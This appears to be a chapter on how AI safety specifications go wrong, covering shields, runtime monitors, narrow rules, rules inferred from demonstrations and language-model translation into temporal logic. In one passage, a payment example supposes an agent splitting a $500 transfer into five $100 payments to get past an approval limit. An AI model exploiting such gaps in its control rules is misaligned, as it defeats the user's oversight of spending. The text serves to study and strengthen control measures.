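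Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers, so better models are not necessarily more independent authors.

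*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The true difference is probably smaller, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the human figures come from separate research that may have used less surprising questions.

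Shared errors also make AI models less reliable judges of specifications. Kim and colleagues had AI models grade other models' answers. A judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be right. For specifications, this would mean giving the judge specifications with known errors, including omissions, and counting how many errors it catches.

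### Shared sources and isolated authors

Authors who never speak to one another may still read the same description of the task. If the owners' account of the warehouse omits the loading bay, five authors, whether people or AI models, could all leave it out, and a tool would report that their specifications were equivalent. The owners could reduce this risk by having the authors interview different people, such as a driver, a safety officer and a customer, instead of giving them all one document. The owners would also have more disagreements to settle as a result.

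Keeping authors apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Specification authors need to ask the owners questions for the same reason, and the owners then have to decide who hears the answers. If they tell everyone, one author's good question can prevent several mistakes, but a careless answer will put the same mistake into every specification.

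## Narrow safety constraints in place of complete objectives

Review and independent authors help people find mistakes in an existing specification, but a system's owners can also reduce mistakes by asking authors to specify less. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply to critics that nobody has to write down everything people value, because a safety specification need only list the situations the system must never enter in one setting. If authors get 1 per cent of clauses wrong, a specification of five clauses has about a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, compared with 99 per cent for one of 500.

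Engineers have good ways to enforce a short rule on a system that nobody fully understands, but the rule may no longer be short once someone has defined its terms.

### How a shield works

A shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build shields from the safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

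One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve while trying to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Building and using the shield takes five steps:

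1. Translate the rules into an automaton, which keeps track of how long the valve has been open or closed.
2. Translate what is known about the tank into a second automaton, which describes every way the water level could change.
3. Combine the two into a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which determines the flow. The agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
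4. Find the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. These states are called the winning region.
5. While the agent runs, block any action that could take it out of the winning region.

The winning region is smaller than the set of states that obey the rules. For example, a tank can hold 95 litres with its valve closed without breaking a rule. But if the agent opens the valve, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and 6 more litres could flow in. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

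A shield works from the start of training and does not depend on how the agent learns. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded agent was still crashing into walls at the end of the experiment, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

The shield has to stay on after training. In one version, it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the agent receives the safe action's reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn which actions are unsafe and may keep choosing them.

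### A shield for the warehouse robot

A shield built from the warehouse's original aisle rule would hold the robot at the entrance forever, because the winning region contains no state in which the robot is in the aisle.

Suppose the owners write a better rule, that the robot must not be moving when a person is less than a metre away. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. The model says that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, so someone could come 3 metres closer in that time. At full speed, the robot must therefore start braking when the person is

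1 + 2 + 3 = 6 metres

away. The shield blocks any action that would leave the robot too little room to stop. Even if the owners reward the robot only for parcels per hour, it cannot trade a near miss for a faster delivery.

This rule covers the forgotten loading bay because it refers to people rather than places. But it allows the robot to park across a fire exit or stack crates where they will later fall on someone.

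The shield also cannot make the robot deliver anything. Shields enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite stretch of behaviour. The warehouse's order rule is not a safety property, because it has no deadline. A 30-minute deadline would make it one, but no shield could guarantee that deadline if people can block the robot all day.

The guarantee also depends on the model being right. A worker on a forklift travelling at 5 metres per second could cover the 6 metres and hit the robot in about a second, while the robot was still braking. Alshiekh's team require the agent to keep the rules only in environments that fit the model, so they count any environment behaviour outside it as a win for the agent. Once the shield detects such behaviour, it stops blocking any actions. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach,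 but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

The shield needs accurate information too. In an experiment with a submarine video game, the agent saw only images of the screen, while the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A warehouse has no simulator to supply this kind of information, so if the cameras miss someone behind a pallet, the shield will let the robot pass at full speed.

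### Reach–avoid problems and backup controllers

To get deliveries as well as safety, the owners can state a reach–avoid problem, in which the system must reach a target without first entering any forbidden state. For a single order, the formula might be

(not moving near a person) U delivered

Authors can write the target and the forbidden states separately, which makes a mistake in the target less likely to hurt anyone. But a formula that forbids a robot from hitting people only "until" it makes its delivery would let it run someone over on the way back. The author needs to add a separate rule that begins with "always".

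Solving a game in advance is practical for 602 states but often not for a system such as a group of aircraft. Engineers can instead use a simplex design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as having three parts: an unverified main controller that normally operates the system, a monitor that checks for imminent violations, and a backup controller that can take over with a safe response. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

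Somebody normally has to prove that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check while the system is running:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of commands to follow it, such as braking to a halt.
3. A decision module predicts the result and accepts the whole sequence only if it would keep the system safe forever.
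4. If the decision module rejects the sequence, the system continues with the last one it accepted.

The system starts with a safe escape plan and replaces it only with another that has passed the check, so it remains safe however badly both controllers perform. Nobody has to prove anything about the main controller, because the decision module only checks whether that controller's next command leaves a way to recover.

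Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s, using neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With a decision module that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest pass was 1,602 feet, and in a test with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet.

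How far apart the aircraft stay depends heavily on the number in the rule. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, but under the decision module the minimum fell to 1,600 feet. Mehmood and colleagues count this as an advantage because the aircraft made smaller detours. But if the person writing the rule had typed 150 instead of 1,500, the aircraft might well have passed about 150 feet apart, and the safety theorem would still have held.

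This design makes the proof easier. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI say it also spares authors from having to define safety as a whole, because engineers only need to verify that the system can recover. But someone still has to specify which states are acceptable, since a recovery counts as safe only if every state along the way is acceptable.

The design also requires an accurate model and a safe action that the system can continue indefinitely. A robot can stop, and in the simulations the aircraft could fly in circles. An AI system treating a patient may have no such action, because stopping treatment can also be fatal.

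### Long definitions behind short rules

The robot's new rule fits in one sentence, but its author must also define "moving", "person" and "less than a metre away". If "moving" means that the wheels are turning, the robot can stand still and swing its arm into someone. If the distance is measured from the robot's centre, a wide load could hit a person who is more than a metre away. If a neural network identifies people in the camera image, part of the definition of "person" is in the network's weights, where no reviewer can read it. Counting all these definitions, as Matichuk's measure does, makes the rule much longer than it looks.

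"The robot must never harm a person" is even shorter and harder to define. Engineers could instead limit the force with which the robot touches anyone. They could measure that force and build a shield to enforce the limit, but the limit would not protect anyone from the smoke of an overheating battery.

Narrow rules can also conflict. For example, the warehouse robot must stop when a fire alarm sounds, but it must never stop in the fire exit. The alarm can sound at any time, so a robot in the exit could always be forced to break one of the rules. No state with the robot in the exit is therefore in the winning region, and a shield built from both rules would never let the robot enter the exit. The owners would discover the conflict when they saw that the robot does not cross the exit, which is much better than discovering it during a fire.

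Each extra rule can conflict with the others and shrink the winning region. If a robot can no longer reach half the shelves, its owners will probably loosen the rules until it can, which may create new omissions.

### The DNA synthesiser dispute

Critics and supporters of provable safety disagree about DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order, partly because the critics take the proposal to require a proof that a given sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that proving this for a new virus would mean simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years. He contrasts this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists cannot yet account for about 40 per cent of human RNA.

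Supporters reply that they had much simpler rules in mind. A rule could bar the machine from making listed pathogens, or allow it to make only sequences that a governing body has approved with a digital signature.

| Rule | What the proof must cover | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing that could harm people | The effects of any sequence on the human body | The biology and the definition of harm |
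| Make nothing that matches a listed pathogen | The software that compares orders with the list | The list and the definition of a match |
| Make only sequences that an authority has signed | The signature check and the machine's resistance to tampering | Each decision to sign |

Biosecurity researchers have also proposed narrow rules. Nouri and Chyba suggest building screening software into DNA synthesizers and basing the list of forbidden sequences on existing rules about who may possess dangerous pathogens and toxins. Whoever writes the specification could then rely on a list that specialists already maintain. For synthesizers small enough to sit on a laboratory bench, IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* proposes cryptographic methods for secure, centralised screening.

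These rules are much easier to prove, but they are weaker than the intent, which is that nobody should make anything dangerous. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls it an open question whether screening can keep up with advances in AI tools. Official policy was also unfinished in October 2025, when *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) urged the US government to release its updated screening framework.

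If a pathogen is missing from a forbidden list, the machine will make it, and perhaps nobody will notice. With an approved list, a forgotten entry becomes an over-constraint, because the machine will refuse to make a harmless sequence that isn't listed. People tend to discover these errors quickly because customers complain, but researchers have to wait for approval whenever they need something new.

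The owners of the warehouse robot could do the same by listing where it may drive fast instead of where it must slow down. If they forgot the loading bay, the robot would lose a little time there but would not endanger anyone.

### Proving a larger system

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 2026 on his blog *Structure and Guarantees* that engineers can sometimes simplify a specification by verifying more. To prove that a C program is correct, for example, they need an exact description of what C programs mean, which is long and easy to get wrong. If they also verify the compiler and the processor, the final theorem only has to describe what the finished machine does, and the description of C becomes an intermediate step in the proof. A mistake in that description will then either make the larger proof fail or have no effect on the result. *The Surprising Security Benefits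 of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) promoted such proofs as a way to change the arms race between attackers and defenders.

Proofs that cover more of a system can expose omissions in a specification that proofs about a single program tend to miss. Suppose the specification for the robot's brakes requires the robot to stop eventually but gives no distance. Brakes that take 50 metres would satisfy it. But engineers who tried to prove that the robot is never moving near a person would fail, because the proof needs the 2-metre stopping distance that the specification left out.

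The same method might have caught the gap in IronFleet's specification. If someone had built a counter on top of IronFleet and tried to prove that it counts each request once, the proof would have failed unless the counter handled repeated requests itself.

Chlipala extends the argument to AI alignment. He compares people to a complicated old program that nobody designed to be easy to specify, and suggests that an AI system's top-level specification may not need to mention people. The system would build its own models of people, and a proof would show that these models help it achieve some ultimate goal. He considers this worth attempting but accepts that people may not be clever enough to write such a specification.

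The argument applies well to the parts of an AI system, such as the robot's brakes, but less well to the system's objective. Verifying the compiler and processor helps because the behaviour of the finished machine is easier to specify than the meaning of C. But if the robot's owners extend their proof to the whole warehouse, and then to the company and its customers, they will need vaguer terms at each stage.

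A mistake in an inner specification is also harmless only with respect to the outer goal. If that goal doesn't mention people, the theorem might still hold when a faulty model leads the system to injure someone. Somebody would still have to compare the outer goal with what people want, without a larger proof to help.

### Payment rules for AI agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that act by calling software tools, and each call is a natural place to check a narrow rule. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, presents a language for writing such rules, called BAPI. His main example is a tool that transfers money, whose specification he improves in stages:

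| Version | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amount in dollars, a payer and a payee |
| 2 | The amount must also be more than zero and at most $100 |
| 3 | The user sets the limit, and the tool may access only the payer's account |
| 4 | A transfer may exceed the limit if a log shows that the user approved that amount for that payee |

Only the system that runs the tools can add entries to the log, so an agent cannot forge an approval.

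Marron points out that the fourth version is still incomplete. If a user approves a $500 payment to a plumber, the agent can make it twice because the approval stays in the log. The limit also applies to each transfer rather than to the total, so with a limit of $100, an agent could send anyone $500 in five transfers without approval. An agent that had learned to avoid delays might well discover this. Marron is illustrating a language rather than protecting a real account, but the example shows how a specialist can refine a very short rule three times and still leave gaps.

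In another of his examples, an agent reads a message about a restaurant bill, asks a language model to work out half of it, and pays a friend. The rule stops the transfer if the model's answer is above the limit, but a wrong answer below the limit still gets paid because the rule doesn't mention the bill.

Marron's results concern software testing. A tool called TECTON uses a BAPI specification to generate tests that run 70 to 90 per cent of the lines of code and find two to four times as many faults as leading automated testing systems, for less than 10 cents in model costs. This is good evidence that the specifications help people find bugs in tools, but Marron does not measure how often the rules stop an agent from doing something its user would forbid.

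BAPI also lets authors add examples to a rule. A sorting rule that requires only that the output be in order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. Adding the example that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 rules that program out. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would still pass, although a language model that had seen the example would be unlikely to write it. Similarly, an example in which the second of two identical payments fails would expose the gap in the payment rule, but the author would first have to think of an agent paying twice.

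## Inferring specifications from demonstrations

Marron's language lets authors add examples to a rule. With enough such examples, an author might not have to write the rule at all. A driver could steer the warehouse robot by remote control for a few shifts, and an algorithm could search for a formula that fits what the driver did. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to design a temporal specification: learning it from good and sometimes bad examples, or stating it explicitly, either as a formula or in a form that software translates into a formula.

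The approach is attractive because people who cannot read temporal logic can still show what they want or say whether a run was acceptable. However, many formulas fit any small set of runs, so the algorithm needs a criterion for choosing among them.

### How a demonstration counts as evidence

The algorithm receives each demonstration as a sequence of moments, with a list of the simple statements that are true at each, such as "person near" or "robot slow". If it has both good and bad examples, it can look for the smallest formula that accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, treat this as the standard form of the problem. They warn that a formula that only lists the differences between the examples will not generalise. If all the examples are good, the smallest formula that accepts them may permit everything.

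Bayes' rule offers a way to choose when there are only good examples:

P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ)

Here φ is a formula, D is the set of demonstrations, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(φ) is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | φ) is how probable these demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were following φ.

Suppose a robot acting at random would satisfy φ in a fraction q of its runs. A demonstrator who always satisfies φ, and has no other preferences, is 1/q times as likely as the random robot to produce any given run that satisfies φ. Each demonstration that satisfies φ therefore multiplies the formula's score by 1/q. A formula that permits everything has a q of 1, so its score doesn't change. If q is 0.1, five demonstrations multiply the score by 100,000, because a demonstrator who wasn't following φ would be very unlikely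 to satisfy it five times by chance.

### Two early methods

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, used this kind of reasoning to teach a simulated robot an extra rule. The robot moved on a grid and already had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. The new rule was that if it stepped in water, it had to dry itself on a special tile before recharging. The algorithm received five demonstrations, a model of how the robot moves, and statements about the colours of the tiles. A small grammar supplied 930 candidate formulas.

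Calculating q was the slow part, so the algorithm didn't calculate it for every candidate. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula scores at least as well, and the algorithm can skip the looser one. It calculated q 172 times and returned exactly the intended rule after about 95 seconds. This was a single example, and the researchers had chosen colours and a grammar that could express that rule.

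Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced a related method in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) and extended it in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021). They built formulas from three of the patterns Dwyer and colleagues had catalogued: something always holds, a subtask eventually gets done, or one subtask comes before another. Their main version needs no model of the environment, because it doubles a formula's score once per clause each time a demonstration fits the whole formula. However, a clause that no demonstration tested raises the score as much as one that every demonstration tested.

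Six people gave the researchers 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The true rules were to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, to put out the pieces the meal required, and to place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favoured longer sequences, the top formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon. No author had written this extra constraint, which all but four of the demonstrations happened to satisfy.

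The team also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat missions that an expert had marked as successes or failures. It predicted the expert's verdicts better than neural networks did, scoring 0.67 to 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.48 to 0.53. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that limit, but it also required friendly forces to shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy fighters and release their weapons, because both were common in successful missions. A force that turned back without losing an aircraft would have achieved the objective but presumably failed the formula. People could, however, identify the unnecessary clauses by reading the formula.

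### Two rules that fit the same five runs

Suppose a driver gives five demonstrations with the warehouse robot. In each, the robot carries a parcel along the aisle, slows down whenever a person is near, and otherwise drives fast. It also crosses the loading bay, which is empty every time. Both of these formulas fit all five runs:

G(person near → slow)

G((person near ∧ in aisle) → slow)

The formulas differ only in how they treat driving fast near a person outside the aisle. None of the demonstrations includes that situation, and a hundred more runs through an empty loading bay would not add it.

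If random driving satisfies the general rule in 10 per cent of runs and the aisle-only rule in 20 per cent, the likelihood favours the general rule by a factor of two after one demonstration and 32 after five. Here the preference for stricter formulas leads to the safer rule. But suppose the driver also kept to the left in all five runs, as a random driver would half the time. Adding "always keep left" to either formula would also multiply its score by 32, so the calculation cannot distinguish a safety rule from a habit.

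The owners can settle both questions by judging new runs. To distinguish between the two formulas, the algorithm could show them this one: "The robot crosses the loading bay at full speed and passes close to a worker. Is that acceptable?" If they say no, the aisle-only rule is wrong, and if they say yes, the general rule is wrong. A run in which the robot keeps right would test the supposed rule about keeping left.

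Roy and Huang (2026) automate this in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their algorithm lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the runs labelled so far, picks two that disagree about a run, and asks a person to label that run. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In their main example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. When the user rejects a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, the algorithm discards a formula with the same fault as the warehouse robot's order rule, since it would have let one delivery count for both pickups.

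Roy and Huang tested the algorithm on 36 formulas of two to seven symbols. It generated up to 5.1 million candidates, and when it compared all those that remained, it found a correct formula every time. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in four simulated environments. These averages include the labels for an initial sample of ten runs. A person could provide that many labels in a short session.

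These numbers come from favourable conditions. The "person" was a program that checked each run against the correct formula, so its judgements were always correct. The researchers also gave the algorithm the size of the correct formula to within one symbol. When they raised the size limit by one more symbol, a single run of the algorithm generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds instead of about eight. At that rate of growth, the algorithm could learn a 100-clause specification only a few clauses at a time.

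The guarantee that the formula is correct also depends on the environment. In a simulated taxi game, "reach the goal" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the goal" count as the same specification, because the game makes it impossible to satisfy one without the other. Two formulas could agree on every run possible in the present warehouse but diverge after the owners add a second door. The owners would have to repeat the questions whenever the building changed.

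In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) relax a different assumption by dispensing with ready-made patterns. A genetic algorithm proposes constraints by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate formulas, and reinforcement learning finds behaviour that obeys them. Their method beat earlier ones on four simulated tasks, and they transferred it to the real-world task of putting a peg into a shallow hole.

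Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for faulty recordings, such as a camera missing a person for a moment. Their algorithm considers every run that differs from the recording by no more than a set number of errors, and requires the formula to fit at least one of these runs. If a recording shows whether each of two statements is true at two moments, and at most one of those four values is wrong, there are five possible runs. They report that the algorithm recovers formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods do.

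### Treating a written objective as evidence

People could also keep writing objectives but have the system take them less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed this for numerical rewards. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment where she expects to use the robot. The written reward is then evidence about what she wanted in that environment, but not necessarily in others.

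In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many grass tiles the robot crosses. If w is the set of weights the designer intends and w̃ is the set she writes down, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each intended reward, given the written one.

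Their example is a robot that must reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. The designer forgets to mention lava because the training map has none. Nothing the robot can do on that map touches lava, so what she wrote is as consistent with a reward that strongly penalises lava as with one that ignores it. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and its uncertainty stays as it was in the prior. The robot then samples some possible rewards and plans for the worst of them at each step. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10, it plans as if the weight were −10 and goes around the lava.

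In simulations where the robot could directly identify each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava, while a robot that followed the written reward often drove into it. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

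If the warehouse robot's owners had tested it only in the aisles, this method would make it cautious in the loading bay. This would turn an omission into an over-constraint, which is usually safer. But the robot would also avoid new things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold, and expect robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions.

The protection also depends on the robot recognising that a situation is new. Suppose the owners had tested it in an empty loading bay and liked how fast it went. If its features recorded its speed and location but not whether people were near, the robot would not recognise a busy loading bay as new. It would take the owners' approval of the test as evidence that it should drive fast there too.

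### Which errors remain

Learning from demonstrations removes most slips in notation. For example, a rule that has "and" where it needs "if … then" requires somebody to be near at all times, so any demonstration with a moment when nobody is near contradicts it. A formula with a missing G ("always") still fits the demonstrations, but it scores lower than the correct one because it permits much more. Demonstrations can also supply requirements that an author would forget to write because everyone obeys them without thinking.

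When an algorithm infers the specification, people can still make errors of meaning, mostly in choosing the vocabulary. Shah and colleagues assume that people have already chosen the statements and defined what makes each one true. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, searched a much larger class of specifications but still relied on a small number of statements chosen in advance. If the warehouse's vocabulary includes "person in aisle" but nothing about people elsewhere, no formula can protect someone in the loading bay, and the algorithm cannot query the owners about that case. If the owners label videos, they might discover the gap by accepting one run and rejecting another that has the same description in that vocabulary. But an algorithm that tolerates labelling mistakes might treat the contradiction as one.

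Inference methods need to tolerate some violations because demonstrators make mistakes. In the 2017 method, a rule that random driving satisfies 10 per cent of the time scores about 900 times as high as a rule that permits everything, even if one of five demonstrations violates it. This is sensible if the driver made a mistake, but if the driver was showing a legitimate exception, the algorithm may learn a rule that is too strict, as happened with the fork and the spoon.

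Omissions about rare dangers are the hardest to correct. Suppose the fire alarm sounds in one run out of a thousand. Random driving then satisfies "stop when the alarm sounds" at least 99.9 per cent of the time, because there is usually no alarm. Seventy-one demonstrations without an alarm would raise that rule's score by at most about 7 per cent, which even a mild prior preference for shorter formulas could outweigh. The owners could stage a fire drill, but if they thought to do that, they could also write the clause themselves.

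Questions help here because an algorithm can construct situations that nobody has demonstrated, but people can also mislead it. Roy and Huang let their simulated user give hints about what kind of requirement was missing. When the algorithm used wrong hints to narrow its search, it found the correct formula in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs, because it stopped widening the search once any formula fitted. Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order in which the algorithm compared formulas, as long as it compared them all.

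Finally, Roy and Huang do not ask users to approve the finished formula, because they think non-experts cannot be expected to tell whether it matches exactly what they want. A user can label random runs instead, but this is a weak check on rare behaviour. A version of the algorithm that asked for fewer labels, because it compared only three competing formulas at a time, returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. Sixty random test runs exposed three of them, and 300 exposed 21. The wrong formulas that passed classified at most 0.2 per cent of random runs differently from the right one, but those could still include every run where a worker is in the loading bay.

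## Specifications written by language models

Instead of driving the warehouse robot or labelling its runs, the owners could describe what they want in English and have a language model write the formula. The work then has four steps:

1. A person states the intent in prose.
2. A model drafts a formal specification.
3. Software checks the draft, for example by confirming that it parses, that some run satisfies it and that it doesn't conflict with the other rules.
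4. The person approves the draft or sends it back.

This is close to the process Ammann expects for guaranteed safe AI. Authors would no longer need to know temporal logic, and notation errors, which affected more than half of the flawed specifications in CLEVER, should become rarer. But the person in the last step still has to decide whether a formula they didn't write matches what they want.

### Intent formalization

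Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that name for the automatic translation of informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or keep only the numbers that appear once and return 1, 3, 4. A model typically writes the first program, and a user who wanted the second may not notice. A specification has to settle the question, and it can take several forms:

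| Form | Content, if the user wants 1, 3, 4 | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | A condition linking any input to its output | Checks the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | A condition in a language designed for proofs | Proves that the condition holds for every input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation made for one kind of program | Generates the program from the description |

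Lahiri recommends starting with a few tests for the points most likely to cause misunderstanding, and paying for stronger forms where reliability matters more.

His own code contract for this example requires that every number in the output appear exactly once in the input, and that every number that appears exactly once in the input be in the output. The output 1, 1, 3, 4 meets both conditions, so the contract permits duplicates in the output of a program meant to remove them. The contract is only an illustration, but it shows how easily an expert can leave a gap in a two-line specification.

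Lahiri says that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, but he proposes an automatic check that uses examples. The specification should accept each correct pair of input and output, and reject the pair after a tool alters the output. The first test can expose requirements that are too strict, and the second can expose missing ones. If the tool changed the output 1, 3, 4 to 1, 3, the contract would reject it. If the tool changed it to 1, 1, 3, 4, the contract would accept it, revealing the missing requirement. The check therefore finds an omission only if the tool makes an alteration that the specification wrongly accepts.

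### Translating English into temporal logic

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, from a team at ETH Zürich, reports the best recent scores for translating English into temporal logic. It tests translators on three benchmarks and counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | 678 instructions for visiting places and handling objects | 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 599 commands for a mine rover |
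|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| The team's small translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small translator runs on a robot's own hardware. For simple instructions, it answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place, and software assembles the answers into a formula. For nested instructions, it chooses one symbol at a time from a list of allowed symbols. These restrictions ensure that every formula is well formed, but a third of the nested formulas are still wrong.

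Even at 97.2 per cent accuracy, a specification of 100 translated rules would have about a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake under the growth model. The rover commands were also relatively easy to translate, because each combines at most three familiar patterns and the statements they refer to were fixed in advance.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 less tidy requirements from real software documents, had six models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83 per cent of the time, and the average across models was about 75 per cent. That average is close to the 72 per cent that researchers scored in Greenman and colleagues' survey, although the survey used different sentences and the models tested here are no longer the newest.

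Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only two syntax errors. In 32 cases the model left out part of the requirement, in 29 it defined one of the simple statements badly, and in 23 a run that breaks the requirement could still satisfy the formula.

One short requirement defeated most of the models. It says that operators may override a system manually except under two special conditions. A typical draft had this form:

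G((automatic mode ∧ not condition 1 ∧ not condition 2) → X override permitted)

This formula guarantees the override in ordinary circumstances but doesn't forbid it under either condition. When condition 1 holds, the left-hand side is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system permits the override. The models got this requirement right only 17 per cent of the time. The warehouse owners could run into the same mistake if they asked that the robot be allowed to drive fast except near people, and received a rule that allows fast driving when nobody is near but doesn't forbid it when someone is.

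The models also did poorly on the requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen. Many drafts covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and the average success rate was 27 per cent.

Generating more drafts helps only if somebody can recognise the right one. Four of the six models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93 per cent of the requirements, but Newcomb and Ochoa point out that the person choosing among them would probably need to know some temporal logic.

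The automatic checks in step 3 don't solve this problem. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator for requirements whose meaning depends on their context. Its formulas were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true in 86.2 per cent of cases, but matched the intended meaning in only 27.8 per cent. At least 58 per cent therefore passed all three checks and were wrong. The other models compared, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, but they are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The checks, which resemble the ones Rozier recommends, would still miss the same kinds of mistake.

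### SWE-Proof

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing a specification helps a model fix real software. It used 500 issues from Python projects, mostly described in loose English, each with a known correct fix and a set of tests. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification for that issue requires the plot's frame to contain every point. It also requires each side of the frame to touch a point, so that an enormous frame doesn't pass.

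An AI agent wrote these reference specifications with the answer in front of it. It could see the correct fix, the faulty code and the tests that the model under evaluation would later have to pass. It also wrote assumptions, called axioms, about existing functions that the fix uses but doesn't change, because verifying all of those would have been impractical. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks:

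- The verifier had to accept the corrected code and reject the faulty code.
- When a tool changed the corrected code one operator at a time, the verifier had to reject a high proportion of the altered versions.
- AI auditors searched for correct behaviour that the specification forbade, and for wrong programs that it accepted.
- Other auditors tested the axioms by running the real functions.
- Software compared the real fix with the version written for the verifier on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
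- A last check rejected specifications that gave away how to fix the issue.

Any failure sent the specification back for revision. Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 and varied the help it received. The ranges below cover three verification systems.

| What Claude received | Issues resolved, according to the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra help | 85.0% |
| A verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
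| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the reference specification | 94.0–96.2% |

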